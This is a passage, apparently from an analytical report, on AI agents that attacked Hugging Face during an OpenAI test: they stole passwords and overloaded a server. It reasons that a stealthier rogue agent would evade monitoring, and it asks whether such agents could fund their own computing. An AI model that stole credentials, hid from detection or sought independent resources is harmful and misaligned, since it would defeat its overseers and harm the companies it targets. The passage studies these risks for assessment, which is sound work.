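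Known incidents probably make defences look more effective than they are. The OpenAI agents sent tens of thousands of messages, overloaded a server and attacked a company that had good monitoring. An agent that stole one password and used it sparingly would be much harder to find, and if it succeeded, it would not appear in any of these reports.

### Paying their own way

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not to build up lasting wealth or power, and most had only days to do it. A system with longer-term aims might have avoided attention and saved the stolen passwords until it needed them. It would also have had to pay for its own computing, whereas OpenAI paid for these agents. Many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If 700 agents each used 10 million tokens at a hypothetical price of $10 per million, the bill would be $70,000, which a rogue system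 would have to earn from the attack to break even.

Agents that hold their own money or have to pay their computing bills would be better evidence about whether a rogue system could support itself. There are few figures for such agents, and neither the blogging agent nor Luna's shop shows an agent supporting itself for long. At the rate Luna was losing money, its starting funds would last about six and a half months.

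METR's 2024 estimate of what rogue agents could earn from fraud has not had a comparable test in practice. No rogue system in the incidents described here competed for long in an open market. The attackers at Hugging Face kept their access for less than three days and never tried to sell anything.
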